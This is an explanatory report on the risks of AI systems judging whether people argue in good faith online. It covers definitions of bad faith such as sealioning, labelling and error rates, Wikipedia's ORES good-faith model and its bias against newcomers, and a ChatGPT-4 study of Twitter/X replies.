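# Risks of AI systems judging whether people are arguing in good faith

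## What arguing in good faith means and where AI is asked to judge it

People argue in good faith when they mean what they say and stay open to reasons. Arguing in bad faith means appearing to argue while pursuing a hidden aim, such as provoking or exhausting other people or derailing the discussion. Moderators, mediators and ordinary readers have long had to tell the two apart, mostly by intuition. AI systems now do part of this work on social networks and in other online communities. The main danger is that a system will label an honest person as dishonest because of how they write.

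Suppose someone in a thread about a city's plan to lower its speed limits writes that lower limits save lives. Another user asks, "Do you have a source for that?" and, after each of two replies, asks again. The user could write exactly the same comment for any of five reasons. A literal-minded user may ask again because the replies mentioned a newspaper article, but the question was about the study behind it and nobody has answered yet. An autistic user might not take the increasingly short replies as a hint to drop the subject (misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people runs in both directions, which researchers call the double empathy problem). Someone writing in a second language may know only one polite way to ask for more and not realize how it sounds the third time. The user may also simply be curious and want to read the study, or may have no interest in a source and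 want to waste the other person's time.

### Honesty, openness and intent

Philosophers of argument have defined the honesty half of the definition fairly exactly. In *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024) describe a sincere arguer as someone who believes the conclusion, believes the premises, and believes that the premises support the conclusion. For the openness half, *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment* (Claeys, 2024) quotes Sullivan and colleagues, who define good faith, roughly, as a willingness to change one's views in the light of some conceivable evidence or argument. A zealot can be sincere without being open in this way. Such a person is a poor partner in a discussion but has no hidden aim, so calling that bad faith stretches the term.

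People disagree about whether bad faith has to be deliberate. The forum post *“Bad faith” means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* argues that it does. Claeys defines it more broadly. Her main example is a 2020 Belgian talk show whose host repeatedly asked his guest, the actress and playwright Sachli Gholamalizad, whether her experiences of racism were real. Although he was friendly and seemed eager to learn, Claeys counts the interview as harassment because he could have known better and kept asking after Gholamalizad had answered in detail. Claeys draws on the existentialist sense of "bad faith", in which people deceive themselves rather than others.

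The strict view fits ordinary usage better and reserves the accusation of dishonesty for people who are dishonest. But Claeys has a point that matters for anyone building an automated judge. A thread shows whether someone repeats a question after a clear answer, and a moderator can act on the repetition without deciding what the person intended.

### Common forms of bad faith

Sealioning means wearing someone down with endless polite requests for evidence that the asker does not want. The term comes from a 2014 web comic by David Malki, in which a sea lion follows a woman into her home and politely demands proof for a remark she made about sea lions. The term spread during Gamergate, a harassment campaign that year against women in the video game industry. Claeys explains that the target can either answer, losing time and energy she needed for her own work, or refuse and look unable to defend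 her view. If she loses her temper, the asker can point out that he stayed polite throughout.

A concern troll pretends to share a group's goals to plant doubts in it. Nyhan (2007) quotes *Time* magazine's definition and its example, a Republican staffer in a 2006 congressional race in New Hampshire. The staffer resigned after reports that he had posted on liberal blogs as a Democrat who thought the party should give up on the race. Nyhan was objecting to another blogger's use of the label for a journalist. He also thought the journalist's article was awful, but said the journalist was not secretly sabotaging anyone's forum.

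Deliberate derailing pulls a discussion away from its subject and keeps it away. *Disruptive online communication* (Paakki, Vepsäläinen and Salovaara, 2021) examines how this works turn by turn in about 500 comment threads from Reddit and newspaper sites, on topics from Brexit to cats. In the paper's account, people who get a reply that makes no sense assume a misunderstanding and ask for an explanation. Instead of explaining, the derailer ignores the question, gives a response that does not match it, or issues a challenge, so the others keep trying to repair a conversation that the derailer wants broken. The paper calls this behaviour "trolling-like", which is sensible because the researchers could observe the conduct but not the aim. *Do Online Trolling Strategies Differ*, a statistical analysis of 49 online conversations, found that covert strategies were more common than overt ones in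 political forums and less common in forums about hobbies and interests.

Wilful misrepresentation means restating facts, or an opponent's position, in a form one knows to be false. Honest people misread each other constantly, so a false restatement alone does not show that the misrepresentation was wilful. Researchers who study false news face the same difficulty. They usually separate disinformation from misinformation by whether the person spreading the false claim meant to deceive, yet the Social Science Research Council suggests it may be best to discuss the two together, because intent is "notoriously difficult to determine".

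### Why motive is hard to read from text

Words alone cannot, even in principle, settle whether someone is arguing in good faith. Dalla Rosa and Mancini point out that sincere and insincere arguments consist of the same acts, making assertions and expressing a standpoint, and have the same aim, to convince the listener. They draw on the philosopher John Searle's point that an insincere promise is still a promise. In the same way, a listener can recognise an argument without knowing what the speaker believes.

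Politeness is weak evidence of good faith. Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* describes automated accounts that "respectfully disagree" with people's posts to goad them into an argument. Sincere people also get angry, so rudeness is weak evidence of bad faith.

When people talk face to face, they can judge each other's intent from voice and facial expression as well as words, and often from years of acquaintance. Online, they may have only a username. Paakki and colleagues note that missing clues to a writer's identity make tone and intent harder to interpret, and that trolls take advantage of this. A user's history matters as much, because a third request for a source comes across differently from someone who has asked forty strangers the same thing this week than from someone who joined yesterday.

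Norms also differ between communities. *The View from the Other Side* (2017) studied KotakuInAction, a Reddit forum for Gamergate supporters, through 13 interviews and more than 100 hours of observation. Opponents of Gamergate used "sealioning" as an accusation, but the forum's members had adopted it as a rule of conduct. They expected one another to supply evidence, partly to check that a poster was not a troll. One interviewee said he asked for gun statistics from 1980 in the middle of a debate, was told that this was "a sealioning question", and was blocked. His story comes from one side only, and the researchers suspected that the people who volunteered for interviews were among the forum's most moderate members. Still, he may well have thought he was following good practice, and the other person may well have seen the same request many times from people asking in bad faith.

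*Modeling Trolling in Social Media Conversations* (2016) separately classifies what a commenter intended, whether the commenter hid or exposed that intention, how the people replying interpreted the comment, and how they chose to respond. The comments in its data are only suspected trolling, and the paper assumes from the start that some of the suspects are innocent. A system that learns from other users' complaints learns how they interpreted a comment, but may learn little about what the commenter intended.

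### Where AI makes or supports the judgment

The first setting is moderation, where a system flags or removes contributions. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that many platforms quickly adopted automated moderation at the start of the Covid pandemic, and Meta has since been moving more of this work to AI. The clearest early example of a machine judging good faith comes from Wikipedia, though it concerned whether someone was trying to help an encyclopedia, not whether they were arguing in good faith. Volunteers used tools such as Huggle and STiki to find and undo damaging edits. According to the developers of a later system, ORES, quoted in The Register (2015), those tools "encourage the rejection of all new editors' changes" as if made in bad faith. ORES had separate models for damage and good faith, so that a reviewer could find clumsy edits by well-meaning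 beginners and respond kindly. In *Help migrate WikiLoop*, the machine learning team at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has since offered "Revert Risk" models as a replacement for both. These predict whether other editors will undo an edit, which, unlike a motive, anyone can check later.

Ranking is a softer use, because the contribution stays up but fewer people see it. Bluesky's *Progress Update* describes a model for detecting replies that are toxic, spammy, off-topic or "posted in bad faith". The social network then moves these replies down in threads, search results and notifications. Bluesky began the experiment in October 2025 to avoid relying on users to report bad replies first. Such a system could move down the third request for a source even if nobody had complained about it.

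In mediation, the output goes to a person trying to settle a dispute. A service for separating couples might have a language model read their messages to each other and alert the mediator when one partner seems to be stalling. The remaining case is group deliberation, where the organisers of an online citizens' assembly might ask a model to summarise several hundred comments on a housing plan and leave out any that look like sabotage. If the model wrongly excludes a comment, its author's view is missing from the record everybody else works from.

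### How a system produces a label

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. People first read a few thousand contributions and mark each as good or bad faith. The program turns each contribution into numbers, which may represent particular words or more abstract patterns, and adjusts the weight of each number until its output matches the human labels as closely as possible. It then gives each new comment a score, say 0.83 for bad faith, and the operator decides what score triggers action. ORES worked this way, with volunteers labelling edits on a screen that hid who had made them. On Italian Wikipedia, its damage model wrongly flagged edits containing "ha", which means "has" in Italian. Developers had put "ha" on a list of informal words because English-speaking vandals type laughter into articles. They removed it after volunteers noticed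 the pattern among the false alarms.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and it can be asked to judge good faith without being trained for that task. The operator describes the task in ordinary words, and the model generates an answer. *In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT-4, by now several generations old, to judge replies on Twitter/X. The prompt listed signs of bad faith (personal attacks, changing the subject, a sarcastic or dismissive tone, simple solutions to complex problems) and signs of good faith (relevance, reasoned disagreement, a respectful tone). These were followed by the original post, the reply, and a "yes or no" question about whether the reply was a good-faith interaction.

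Two features of that prompt matter for the speed-limit thread. Most of its signs of bad faith describe conduct, so a sincere person who is sarcastic, or who thinks the problem is simple, can count as acting in bad faith. The model also received only one post and one reply, so it had no way to determine whether a request for a source was the first or the third.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a forum runs a system on 1,000 comments and somehow knows the true motive behind each. The numbers here are made up.

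| | Really in bad faith | Really in good faith | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled bad faith | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Labelled good faith | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all comments that are in bad faith, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of bad-faith comments that the system catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. A false positive is a good-faith comment labelled as bad faith, and the false positive rate is the share of good-faith comments labelled this way, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of bad-faith labels that are correct, here 80 of 170, or about 47%. More than half of the comments this system labels as bad faith are therefore in good faith, even though it labels 90% of good-faith comments correctly.

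Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Chen and colleagues found that human coders classified 68.3% of replies to posts by large news outlets and US government accounts as bad faith. At that base rate, with the table's recall and false positive rate, precision would rise to about 95%. A vendor's precision figure from a hostile comment section is therefore a poor guide to how the product will perform in a friendly one.

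Kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the table, the system labels 890 comments correctly, or 89%. Because most comments are in good faith and the system labels most of them that way, random labelling in the same proportions would already be correct for 76.4% (0.17 × 0.10 for bad faith plus 0.83 × 0.90 for good faith). Kappa divides the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, which gives (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. A system that labelled every comment as good faith would be correct 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

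Studies have no record of people's true motives, so they use human labels instead. A recall of 80% therefore means that the system found 80% of what the labellers called bad faith. If the labellers misread autistic or second-language writers, a system that copies their judgments will score well and repeat the mistake. Moderators have their own working definitions and may not agree with the labellers about what to look for.

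Honest people wrongly judged to be arguing in bad faith lose a hearing and, if they are told of the judgment, also face an accusation about their character. Newcomers, who have no reputation to counter the label, are vulnerable, as are people whose style differs from the majority's. Other readers also lose out when the question was a good one. When bad faith goes undetected, the target keeps answering, and others in the thread may come to think she has no answer. Claeys argues that these targets are most often people whose experiences the public knows least about, because ignorance about them is so easily mistaken for curiosity.

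## Defining bad faith and collecting human labels for it

A classifier copies the judgments in its training data, so its designers first have to tell the labellers what to count as bad faith. They can define it by motive, by observable conduct, or by refusal to correct that conduct after a warning. Each definition risks mislabelling different honest people.

### Motive, conduct and refusal

Under a motive definition, labellers mark a comment as bad faith if they think its author has a hidden aim. Most people mean something like this by bad faith. For example, according to *On the concept of "good faith"*, the test on Boing Boing's online forum is whether a user has an ulterior motive for posting or genuinely believes what they are saying. But labellers have to guess at motives. When two of them disagree, nobody can check who is right, and a labeller who is always wrong about people writing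 in a second language never finds out.

A conduct definition lists things people do, such as repeating a question after a clear answer or attributing to an opponent a view she has already rejected. *Norm violations in online discourse* argues that moderators should target norm violations of this kind. The paper separates civil norms, which concern how people treat each other, from epistemic norms, which concern how they handle claims and evidence. The researchers studied how users responded to eight recurring types of violation and found fairly consistent views on incivility but wide disagreement on epistemic violations. This is a problem for labelling bad faith because most of the relevant conduct is epistemic. Sealioning, for example, is polite. Labellers can see conduct more easily than motive, but they may still disagree about whether it is an offence.

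The refusal definition borrows the idea of "repair" from the study of conversation, where it means clearing up a misunderstanding, an error or a disagreement. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), which compares Reddit with Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, shows how to measure repair from text alone. Researchers find a challenge to a comment, check whether the commenter comes back, and then check whether the new comment repairs anything, for example with a clarification, an apology or some evidence. Labellers can do this without guessing anyone's motive, but they need to be careful with silence. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users there often start repairs without completing them, and someone who has closed the app looks the same as someone who is ignoring the challenge. It seems safer to count people as refusing only if they come back and carry on as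 before.

### How Reddit moderators use the term

Moderators seem to favour something close to the refusal definition. Heitmayer (2026) reports on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators, who together oversaw 123 of the site's forums (subreddits). Heitmayer notes that people routinely break norms such as civility and rationality even in discussions that turn out well, although theories of deliberation hold that good discussion depends on those norms. For the moderators, a lot depended on what happened after someone broke a norm, and they used "bad faith" for people who repeatedly refuse to repair their violations.

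Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Assessing the quality of online dialogue* (2024), develops the same model and draws on interviews with moderators. These moderators cared less about violations than about the intentions behind them. They used warnings to find out what those intentions were and to give people a chance to change, since someone who rewrites a comment after a warning probably meant no harm.

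This approach conflicts with equality, roughly the norm that everyone should have the same chance to take part. In Heitmayer's analysis, the moderators' views generally matched deliberative theory on civility and rationality but departed from it here, because they put excluding people who act in bad faith ahead of equality. That is easy to defend if the excluded person was driving everyone else away, but harder if moderators warn some kinds of people more readily than others, since only people who have been warned can ignore a warning. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, because they record what moderators say they do.

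Moderators also disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit, found that disagreement affects one in seven moderation cases. Language models had more difficulty with cases that human moderators needed to discuss. A dataset with a single label per comment hides these disagreements. Dataset builders can avoid this by having several people label each comment and keeping all the labels.

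### A forum that requires openness and bans the accusation

On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Posters must hold the view themselves, explain their reasoning, and reply within three hours. They must also show openness to changing their view in response to reasons, which is one half of good faith. If a comment changes their view, they award its author a "delta" (∆).

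Yet the rules also bar users from accusing the poster or anyone else of arguing in bad faith. Users who have doubts should ask clarifying questions instead, and can message the moderators if the behaviour continues. An accusation of bad faith is hard to disprove, and the accused person usually starts defending their character instead of discussing the original subject. Moderators, by contrast, can look at a whole thread before deciding whether someone has shown any openness. If software displayed a "bad faith" label next to a comment, the label would be a public accusation of the kind that the forum bars its own members from making.

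The forum's records have problems as ready-made labels. A delta is decent evidence that someone was open to reasons, but the lack of one is poor evidence that they weren't, because the arguments may just have been weak. Removed comments can also mislead. Stuart Johnson, who moderated the forum for several years, removed at least hundreds of comments under one of its rules and came to think that the rule "rewards aloofness and punishes sincerity". In his view it favoured people "pretending to be wise" over people with more experience and more deeply held opinions. He recalled this as easily users' most common frustration with moderation. A classifier trained on such removals might well learn to treat calm as a sign of good faith.

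### One sealioning thread under three definitions

In the thread about speed limits, a user asks for a source three times. Suppose a moderator writes, "You have had two answers. Please say what is missing from them or leave it there." The table shows how four people would fare.

| Who is asking | Motive | Conduct (repeated question) | Refusal after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the study, got only a newspaper article, and now explains this | Good faith | Bad faith | Good faith |
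| Wants to waste the other person's time, but stops after the warning | Bad faith | Bad faith | Good faith |
| Wants to waste the other person's time, and asks again in new words | Bad faith | Bad faith | Bad faith |
| Wants to understand, misreads the warning, and asks again | Good faith | Bad faith | Bad faith |

The motive column is right in every row, but only because the table states what each person wants. No moderator has that information.

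A more careful conduct rule would count only questions repeated after an answer that addressed them. It would clear the person who wanted the study, but somebody would have to judge whether the newspaper article was an adequate answer. The person who misreads the warning is the most worrying case, because the refusal definition makes an honest person look defiant. A clearer warning would help, such as "Please do not ask for a source again in this thread", which is harder to misread than a request to say what is missing or leave it there.

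Labelling people only after they refuse to correct their conduct leads to fewer false accusations but more missed cases. In the made-up forum from earlier, the system labelled 170 comments as bad faith, 80 correctly and 90 wrongly. Suppose each comment has a different author and moderators warn all 170. If 80 of the 90 honest people correct their conduct and 40 of the 80 people acting in bad faith carry on, 50 people get the label, 40 of them correctly. Precision rises from 47% to 80%, but recall falls from 80% to 40%. That recall might be too low for a forum where one persistent sealion can ruin a week of discussion, but the trade-off looks worthwhile where a label leads to a ban.

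### Wikipedia's good-faith model

Wikipedia has years of experience with a model that scores good faith, although it scores edits to articles and not arguments. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes how the model came about. Aaron Halfaker, who led the development of ORES at Wikimedia, and his team asked patrollers (volunteers who check new edits) what they wanted to detect. They learned that "damaging" covered two kinds of edit. Some came from people who seemed interested only in causing harm. Others made an article worse but looked like mistakes by people trying to help, and Wikipedians already called these "good faith".

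The team therefore designed a labelling form that let volunteers distinguish the two kinds of damage, and trained the separate damage and good-faith models on their labels. Hiding the editor's identity from the volunteers reduces bias against particular kinds of editor, but Halfaker and Geiger acknowledge that it does nothing about bias against particular kinds of content.

Bad faith is rare on Wikipedia, so collecting labelled examples of it is slow. The published statistics for the English damage model cover 19,445 labelled edits, of which only 743 were damaging. *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* estimates that one in 20 edits on English Wikipedia has problems and only about half of those are intentional vandalism. At that rate, volunteers have to label 20,000 edits to find about 500 in bad faith.

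The models learn from features of the edit, such as informal words, and from facts about the editor, such as whether they have registered and how new their account is. Patrollers see the results as filters on Recent Changes, a running list of new edits. There are up to three bad-faith filters, for edits that "may be", are "likely" or are "very likely" in bad faith. By default, "likely bad faith" uses the threshold that catches the most bad-faith edits while keeping precision at 60% or more, so up to four in ten of these flags can be wrong by design. Wikimedia's bug report *fiwiki RC filters classify all edits as 'very likely bad faith'* (2023) gives figures for how the filters performed in two languages.

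| Filter | Minimum bad-faith score | Share of edits flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, "likely" | 0.263 | 2.5% | 46.9% | 60.1% |
| Czech, "may be" | 0.05 | 8.3% | 90.1% | 24.3% |
| Czech, "likely" | 0.519 | 2.0% | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Czech, "very likely" | 0.882 | 0.1% | 6.4% | 100% |

On Czech Wikipedia, the filter that catches nine in ten bad-faith edits is wrong about three in four of the edits it flags. The filter that flagged no good-faith edits in testing catches about one in sixteen bad-faith edits. Finnish Wikipedia has no "very likely" filter because no threshold reached the required 90% precision. The models have these limits even though the communities concerned helped build them. Their task is also probably easier than judging an argument, because vandals often write obvious nonsense, whereas sealions try to look sincere.

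The minimum scores in the table also differ between languages. Reaching 60% precision takes a minimum score of 0.263 in Finnish and 0.519 in Czech. The model's "probability" of bad faith is therefore not the chance that a flag is correct. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* tells developers to use each model's test statistics when choosing a threshold.

### "Right 99.8% of the time"

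In 2016 Wikimedia staff wanted a simple way to tell the public how accurate the good-faith model was. Halfaker proposed saying that it finds 95% of good-faith edits and is correct 99.8% of the time when it calls an edit good faith (Wikimedia, *Work up a stat to characterize accuracy of ORES's good- and bad-faith predictions*, 2016). These figures measure how well the model recognises good faith and are little help in judging its accusations of bad faith.

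By the help page's estimate, about 975 of every 1,000 edits on English Wikipedia are in good faith and 25 are in bad faith. The model finds 95% of the good-faith edits, or 926. If it is right 99.8% of the time when it calls an edit good faith, it also mislabels about two bad-faith edits as good faith. Of the remaining 72 edits, 23 are in bad faith and 49 are in good faith. A patroller who treated all 72 as bad faith would misjudge about two-thirds of them.

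By the same measure, a useless program that called every edit good faith would find 100% of the good-faith edits and be right 97.5% of the time.

A participant in the same discussion asked which good-faith edits make up the missing 5%. The project aimed to find damaging edits made in good faith, so that experienced editors could help the people who made them. These are likely to be the edits the model misses, because harmless edits are easier to recognise as well-meant. Someone also asked how accurately the model predicts bad faith. Wikimedia closed the task without an answer.

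### Did the labellers judge intent?

The good-faith model is useful only if it differs from the damage model. At first the two seemed to give the same information. Halfaker reported in *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia* that a team had looked for edits that were both "likely" damaging and "very likely" in good faith, and found none. He wondered whether the models had failed or the team had chosen the wrong thresholds.

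Thresholds were at least part of the problem. In Wikimedia's *Adjust ORES levels on en.wiki to get better overlap*, the team decided to lower the required precision from 99.5% to 99% for good faith and from 60% to 45% for damage. Wikimedia's *Status update (June 3rd, 2017)* (2017) reports that Halfaker's team had shown enough overlap between the two to help editors find well-meaning newcomers in difficulty. At 45% precision, more than half of the edits flagged as damaging could be flagged wrongly, though this matters less when a flag leads to an offer of help.

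Wikimedia's machine learning team later became more sceptical. According to Wikimedia's *ORES* page, the team noticed a "huge (inverse) correlation" between the two models and concluded that people tend to treat good faith as "1-damaging". On this reading, labellers who were supposed to judge intent mostly judged the quality of the edit and ticked the matching box. This is plausible, since volunteers working through a long list with no information about the editor had little else to go on.

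But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 5% of edits are damaging and that labellers judge exactly half of these to be in bad faith, and no others. They are then distinguishing carefully between vandals and clumsy helpers. Even so, the correlation between damage and bad faith would be

(0.025 − 0.05 × 0.025) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 0.70,

and the correlation between damage and good faith would be −0.70. Most edits are both harmless and well-meant, and they push the correlation up whatever the labellers do with the rest. The two models also share many features, which pushes their scores together further. A better check is to look only at damaging edits and count how many the labellers marked as good faith. If the share is close to zero, they were not judging intent. Anyone collecting labels for arguments can run the same check on rude or badly reasoned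 comments.

Single contributions may also be the wrong thing to label. In an interview quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Studies*, Halfaker said that someone with a series of bad scores is probably a vandal, while someone with mostly good scores and a couple of bad ones probably means well. A labeller who sees only one edit cannot make that comparison.

### From good faith to "revert risk"

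Wikimedia's replacement, Revert Risk, predicts whether other editors will undo an edit. Every revert in Wikipedia's history serves as a label, so nobody has to label edits by hand. Wikimedia can therefore train the model on far more data, retrain it when behaviour changes, and offer it in every language. According to Wikimedia, Revert Risk outperforms ORES's damage model in almost all scenarios when both are tested on predicting reverts, but this test favours Revert Risk because it was trained on reverts.

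Halfaker, who had by then left Wikimedia, objected on Wikimedia's technical mailing list in September 2023. He argued that the wikis need to tell intentional from unintentional damage, and that research had shown why the distinction matters to how their communities function. He added that reverts are a poor signal of damage and cause problems when patrollers rely on them. His preliminary results showed that Revert Risk performed significantly worse than the older models for patrolling English Wikipedia.

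Wikimedia's engineers gave mainly practical reasons for the change. Luca Toscano replied that most of the old models had never been retrained on newer data and that a small team could not maintain hundreds of them. He added that people who had moved their tools to Revert Risk were happy with it. His colleague Chris pointed out that, after years of work, the old approach covered only about 33 of some 330 wikis. Another participant, Samuel Klein, suggested a single model that would give separate scores for good faith, damage and the likelihood of a revert, since these are related but different.

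Both sides have a point, but Halfaker's objection matters more for a forum that wants to judge arguments. Patrollers undo edits for many reasons, and a well-meaning beginner's mistake gets the same label as vandalism. Similarly, a model trained on a forum's removals would learn to predict what its moderators remove. Those predictions are useful as long as the score isn't presented as a measure of bad faith.

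The good-faith model was still running in 2026. Wikimedia no longer retrains it or extends it to new wikis, but has promised not to remove it without consulting the community. Wikimedia repaired the Recent Changes filters when they stopped working in February 2026. It plans to add Revert Risk alongside the older filters, but the task for this, *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, was still open in March 2026. Wikimedia has also been preparing to add the new filter to Wikipedias that never had a good-faith model. Patrollers there will see an estimate of how likely an edit is to be undone, but not of whether its author meant well.

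### The penalty for being new or anonymous

Soon after ORES launched, users complained that its models for detecting damaging edits were biased against anonymous editors. Halfaker and Geiger report that the team tested this by rescoring the same edits after changing only the information about the editor. The early models flagged nearly all edits as damaging when the team labeled the editor as anonymous or new. A different type of model, which combines many small decision trees, could still separate good edits from bad ones in the same test.

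The switch reduced the penalty but did not remove it. In one example, the estimated probability that an edit was damaging was 6.1% if the editor was registered and 8.8% if the editor was anonymous. Even that small difference can push an edit over a threshold.

Ignoring the editor would make the models less accurate. ORES's developers measured the loss with AUC, which for a good-faith model is the chance that it ranks a random good-faith edit above a random bad-faith one. Without information about the editor, AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.897 on Persian Wikipedia, from 0.923 to 0.863 on Portuguese Wikipedia and from 0.899 to 0.795 on Turkish Wikipedia. The share of pairs that the Turkish model misranked rose from about one in ten to about one in five.

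Newcomers make more bad edits on average, so knowing that an editor is new helps the model. But using that information counts against honest newcomers because of what other newcomers have done, and they can do nothing about it except wait. Models trained on reverts have another problem. Patrollers can usually see who made an edit before they undo it, so any prejudice they have ends up in the labels. If a model seems less accurate without newcomer status, that may partly be because it no longer reproduces this prejudice.

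Wikidata, the database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, had a more extreme case. In *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*, Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019) found that a leading vandalism detector gave harmless edits by new and anonymous users far higher vandalism scores than harmless edits by established users. The bias ratio, their measure of this gap, was 310.7. They built a model that avoided the main sources of bias and cut the ratio to 11.9, with an AUC of 0.963. Most of the bias was therefore avoidable, although a ratio of 11.9 is still far from equal treatment.

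Flagging edits can also help newcomers, because patrollers have their own prejudices. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* compared edits that fell just above and just below the thresholds of Wikipedia's damage filters. Patrollers undid flagged edits more often, and the effect was strongest for established editors, whose edits they might otherwise have trusted without checking. An auditor assessing whether a tool is unfair needs to compare it with what moderators did before they had it.

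### When every edit was in bad faith

Around the start of August 2023, editors on Finnish Wikipedia noticed that the filters were marking almost every edit as "very likely bad faith". One edit, to an article about Andranik Ozanjan, was marked this way even though the model had put the probability that it was in good faith at more than 99.9999999%.

The model was working properly. Wikimedia was moving ORES to new servers, and according to the bug report, the fault was in the software that turns scores into labels. That software had always fetched a list of thresholds from ORES and matched them to the filter names by their order in the list. The new version read the thresholds from a file that listed them in a different order, so the threshold for "may be bad faith" was assigned to "very likely bad faith". On Finnish Wikipedia this threshold was zero, so every edit's score met it.

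On Czech Wikipedia, where the equivalent threshold was 0.05, a volunteer reported that the filters marked all edits by unregistered users as "very likely bad". Wikimedia switched all wikis back to the old system on August 7 and later replaced the list with fixed numbers for each filter. Wikidata's damage filters had a similar problem in 2017, when a user complained to Wikimedia (2017) that half their watchlist was red with warnings about trusted users.

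Finnish patrollers noticed quickly because the result was absurd. They might have taken much longer to notice a fault that doubled the number of accusations or affected only newcomers. An alarm that goes off whenever the share of flagged contributions moves far from its usual level would help. For "likely bad faith" on Finnish Wikipedia, that level is 2.5%. The incident also revealed that the "may be bad faith" filter had been flagging every Finnish edit even when it worked as intended, so its precision of 3.3% was just the base rate.

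### Labels for insincere questions and perceived propaganda

A dataset from the question-and-answer site Quora comes closer to sealioning. For a 2018 competition, *Quora Insincere Questions Classification*, Quora released about 1.3 million questions, with roughly 6% of them labeled "insincere". It defined an insincere question as one "intended to make a statement rather than look for helpful answers". This definition is based on motive, but the signs Quora listed are mostly features of the text, such as an exaggerated tone, disparaging remarks about a group, false premises, and sexual content meant to shock.

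A polite "Do you have a source for that?" shows none of these signs. A classifier trained on this data would probably miss it, even on the third request, because the data contains each question without its conversation. Conversely, someone who sincerely believes a false premise can easily get the label. Quora warned that the labels contain some noise and that the mix of questions does not represent the whole site, so the 6% should not be used as a base rate elsewhere.

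Labels can also reflect a comment's popularity. In a Romanian study of comments that people perceived as propaganda, a comment's low rating predicted the label better than its text did. The raters may have been good at spotting propaganda, or they may have disliked the same opinions as the labellers. In the second case, a model that uses ratings would learn to treat unpopular views as dishonest. Wikipedia's labelling form hid the editor's name for a similar reason, and a forum can just as easily hide a comment's votes from labellers.

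## Prompting a language model to judge, and setting the threshold

Chen and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran the most direct test of how well a language model judges good faith, comparing ChatGPT-4's labels for replies on Twitter/X with human labels. They gathered 601 posts from 2024, each with at least 100 comments, from eight large news outlets and 26 US government agencies. They chose 400 replies at random and dropped three that were not in English. Two people labelled each reply independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

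| | People: good faith | People: bad faith | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: good faith | 103 | 19 | 122 |
| ChatGPT: bad faith | 23 | 252 | 275 |
| Total | 126 | 271 | 397 |

ChatGPT caught 252 of the 271 bad-faith replies, a recall of 93%. It also labelled 23 of the 126 good-faith replies as bad faith, a false positive rate of 18.3%. With only 126 good-faith replies, the true false positive rate for replies of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 26%.

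Chen and colleagues give three different figures for the share of verified accounts' replies that are in bad faith. Twitter/X tends to show these replies first. The abstract gives 91.7%, but the results section gives 81.3%, based on ChatGPT's labels for all 31,283 unique replies the researchers collected. The human labels for the sample of 397 replies give 78.1%. The conclusion repeats 81.3%, so the figure in the abstract is probably a mistake. ChatGPT also found more bad faith in the full set (75.1%) than in the sample (69.3%). A random sample of that size would rarely differ this much from the full set by chance, so the error rates measured on it may not hold exactly even for the rest of the study's data.

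### Did ChatGPT do as well as a person?

Chen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT performed at the level of a human coder. The two human coders agreed with each other on 87.7% of replies, with a kappa of 0.64. ChatGPT appeared to do better, agreeing with the final labels on 89.4% of replies according to the table (89.0% according to the text), with a kappa of 0.75.

The first comparison is between two individuals, while the second is between ChatGPT and the decision of a small panel, so the two are not directly comparable. But we can use the table to calculate how often a single coder matched the panel's decision. When the two coders agreed, both matched the final label. When they disagreed, the third coder sided with one of them, so exactly one matched. The average coder therefore matched the final labels on 87.7% of replies plus half of the remaining 12.3%, or about 94%. That is about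 24 mismatches, against 42 for ChatGPT. This comparison is biased in the coders' favor, because their own votes produced the final labels.

It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT with each coder separately. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their figures set limits on it. The two coders disagreed on about 49 replies, and ChatGPT must have agreed with exactly one of them on each. Its average agreement with a single coder was between 83%, if all 42 of its mismatches were on replies where the coders agreed, and 94%, if all were on replies where they disagreed. The coders' agreement with each other falls within this range, so ChatGPT may have been better or worse than another human coder.

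The human coders' kappa of 0.64 also looks too low. If they had labelled 68% of replies as bad faith, as the final labels do, 87.7% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.72. With the same agreement, a kappa of 0.64 would mean they labelled about 78% as bad faith. They would then have agreed on bad faith for at least 72% of replies, and the third coder could not have brought the final share down to 68%. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the figures describe different sets of replies.

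### Manner and motive in the prompt

High agreement between the model and people is only as useful as the definition they both apply. In the paper, Chen and colleagues define bad faith partly by motive, including "strategic" derailment and "deliberate" misrepresentation. Their signs of good faith include genuine questions and a willingness to consider other views. The prompt leaves out most of this. It replaces deliberate misrepresentation with "misinformation or misrepresentation of facts", which covers honest mistakes, and omits willingness to consider other views. Besides sarcasm and simple solutions, its signs of bad faith include lack of depth and broad unsupported statements.

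Under the post about speed limits, a sincere comment such as "Just put up cameras. Problem solved, genius" would fit the prompt's description of bad faith. But a sealion could post a respectful, relevant comment such as "Thank you for this. Do you have a source?" every day without matching any of the listed signs.

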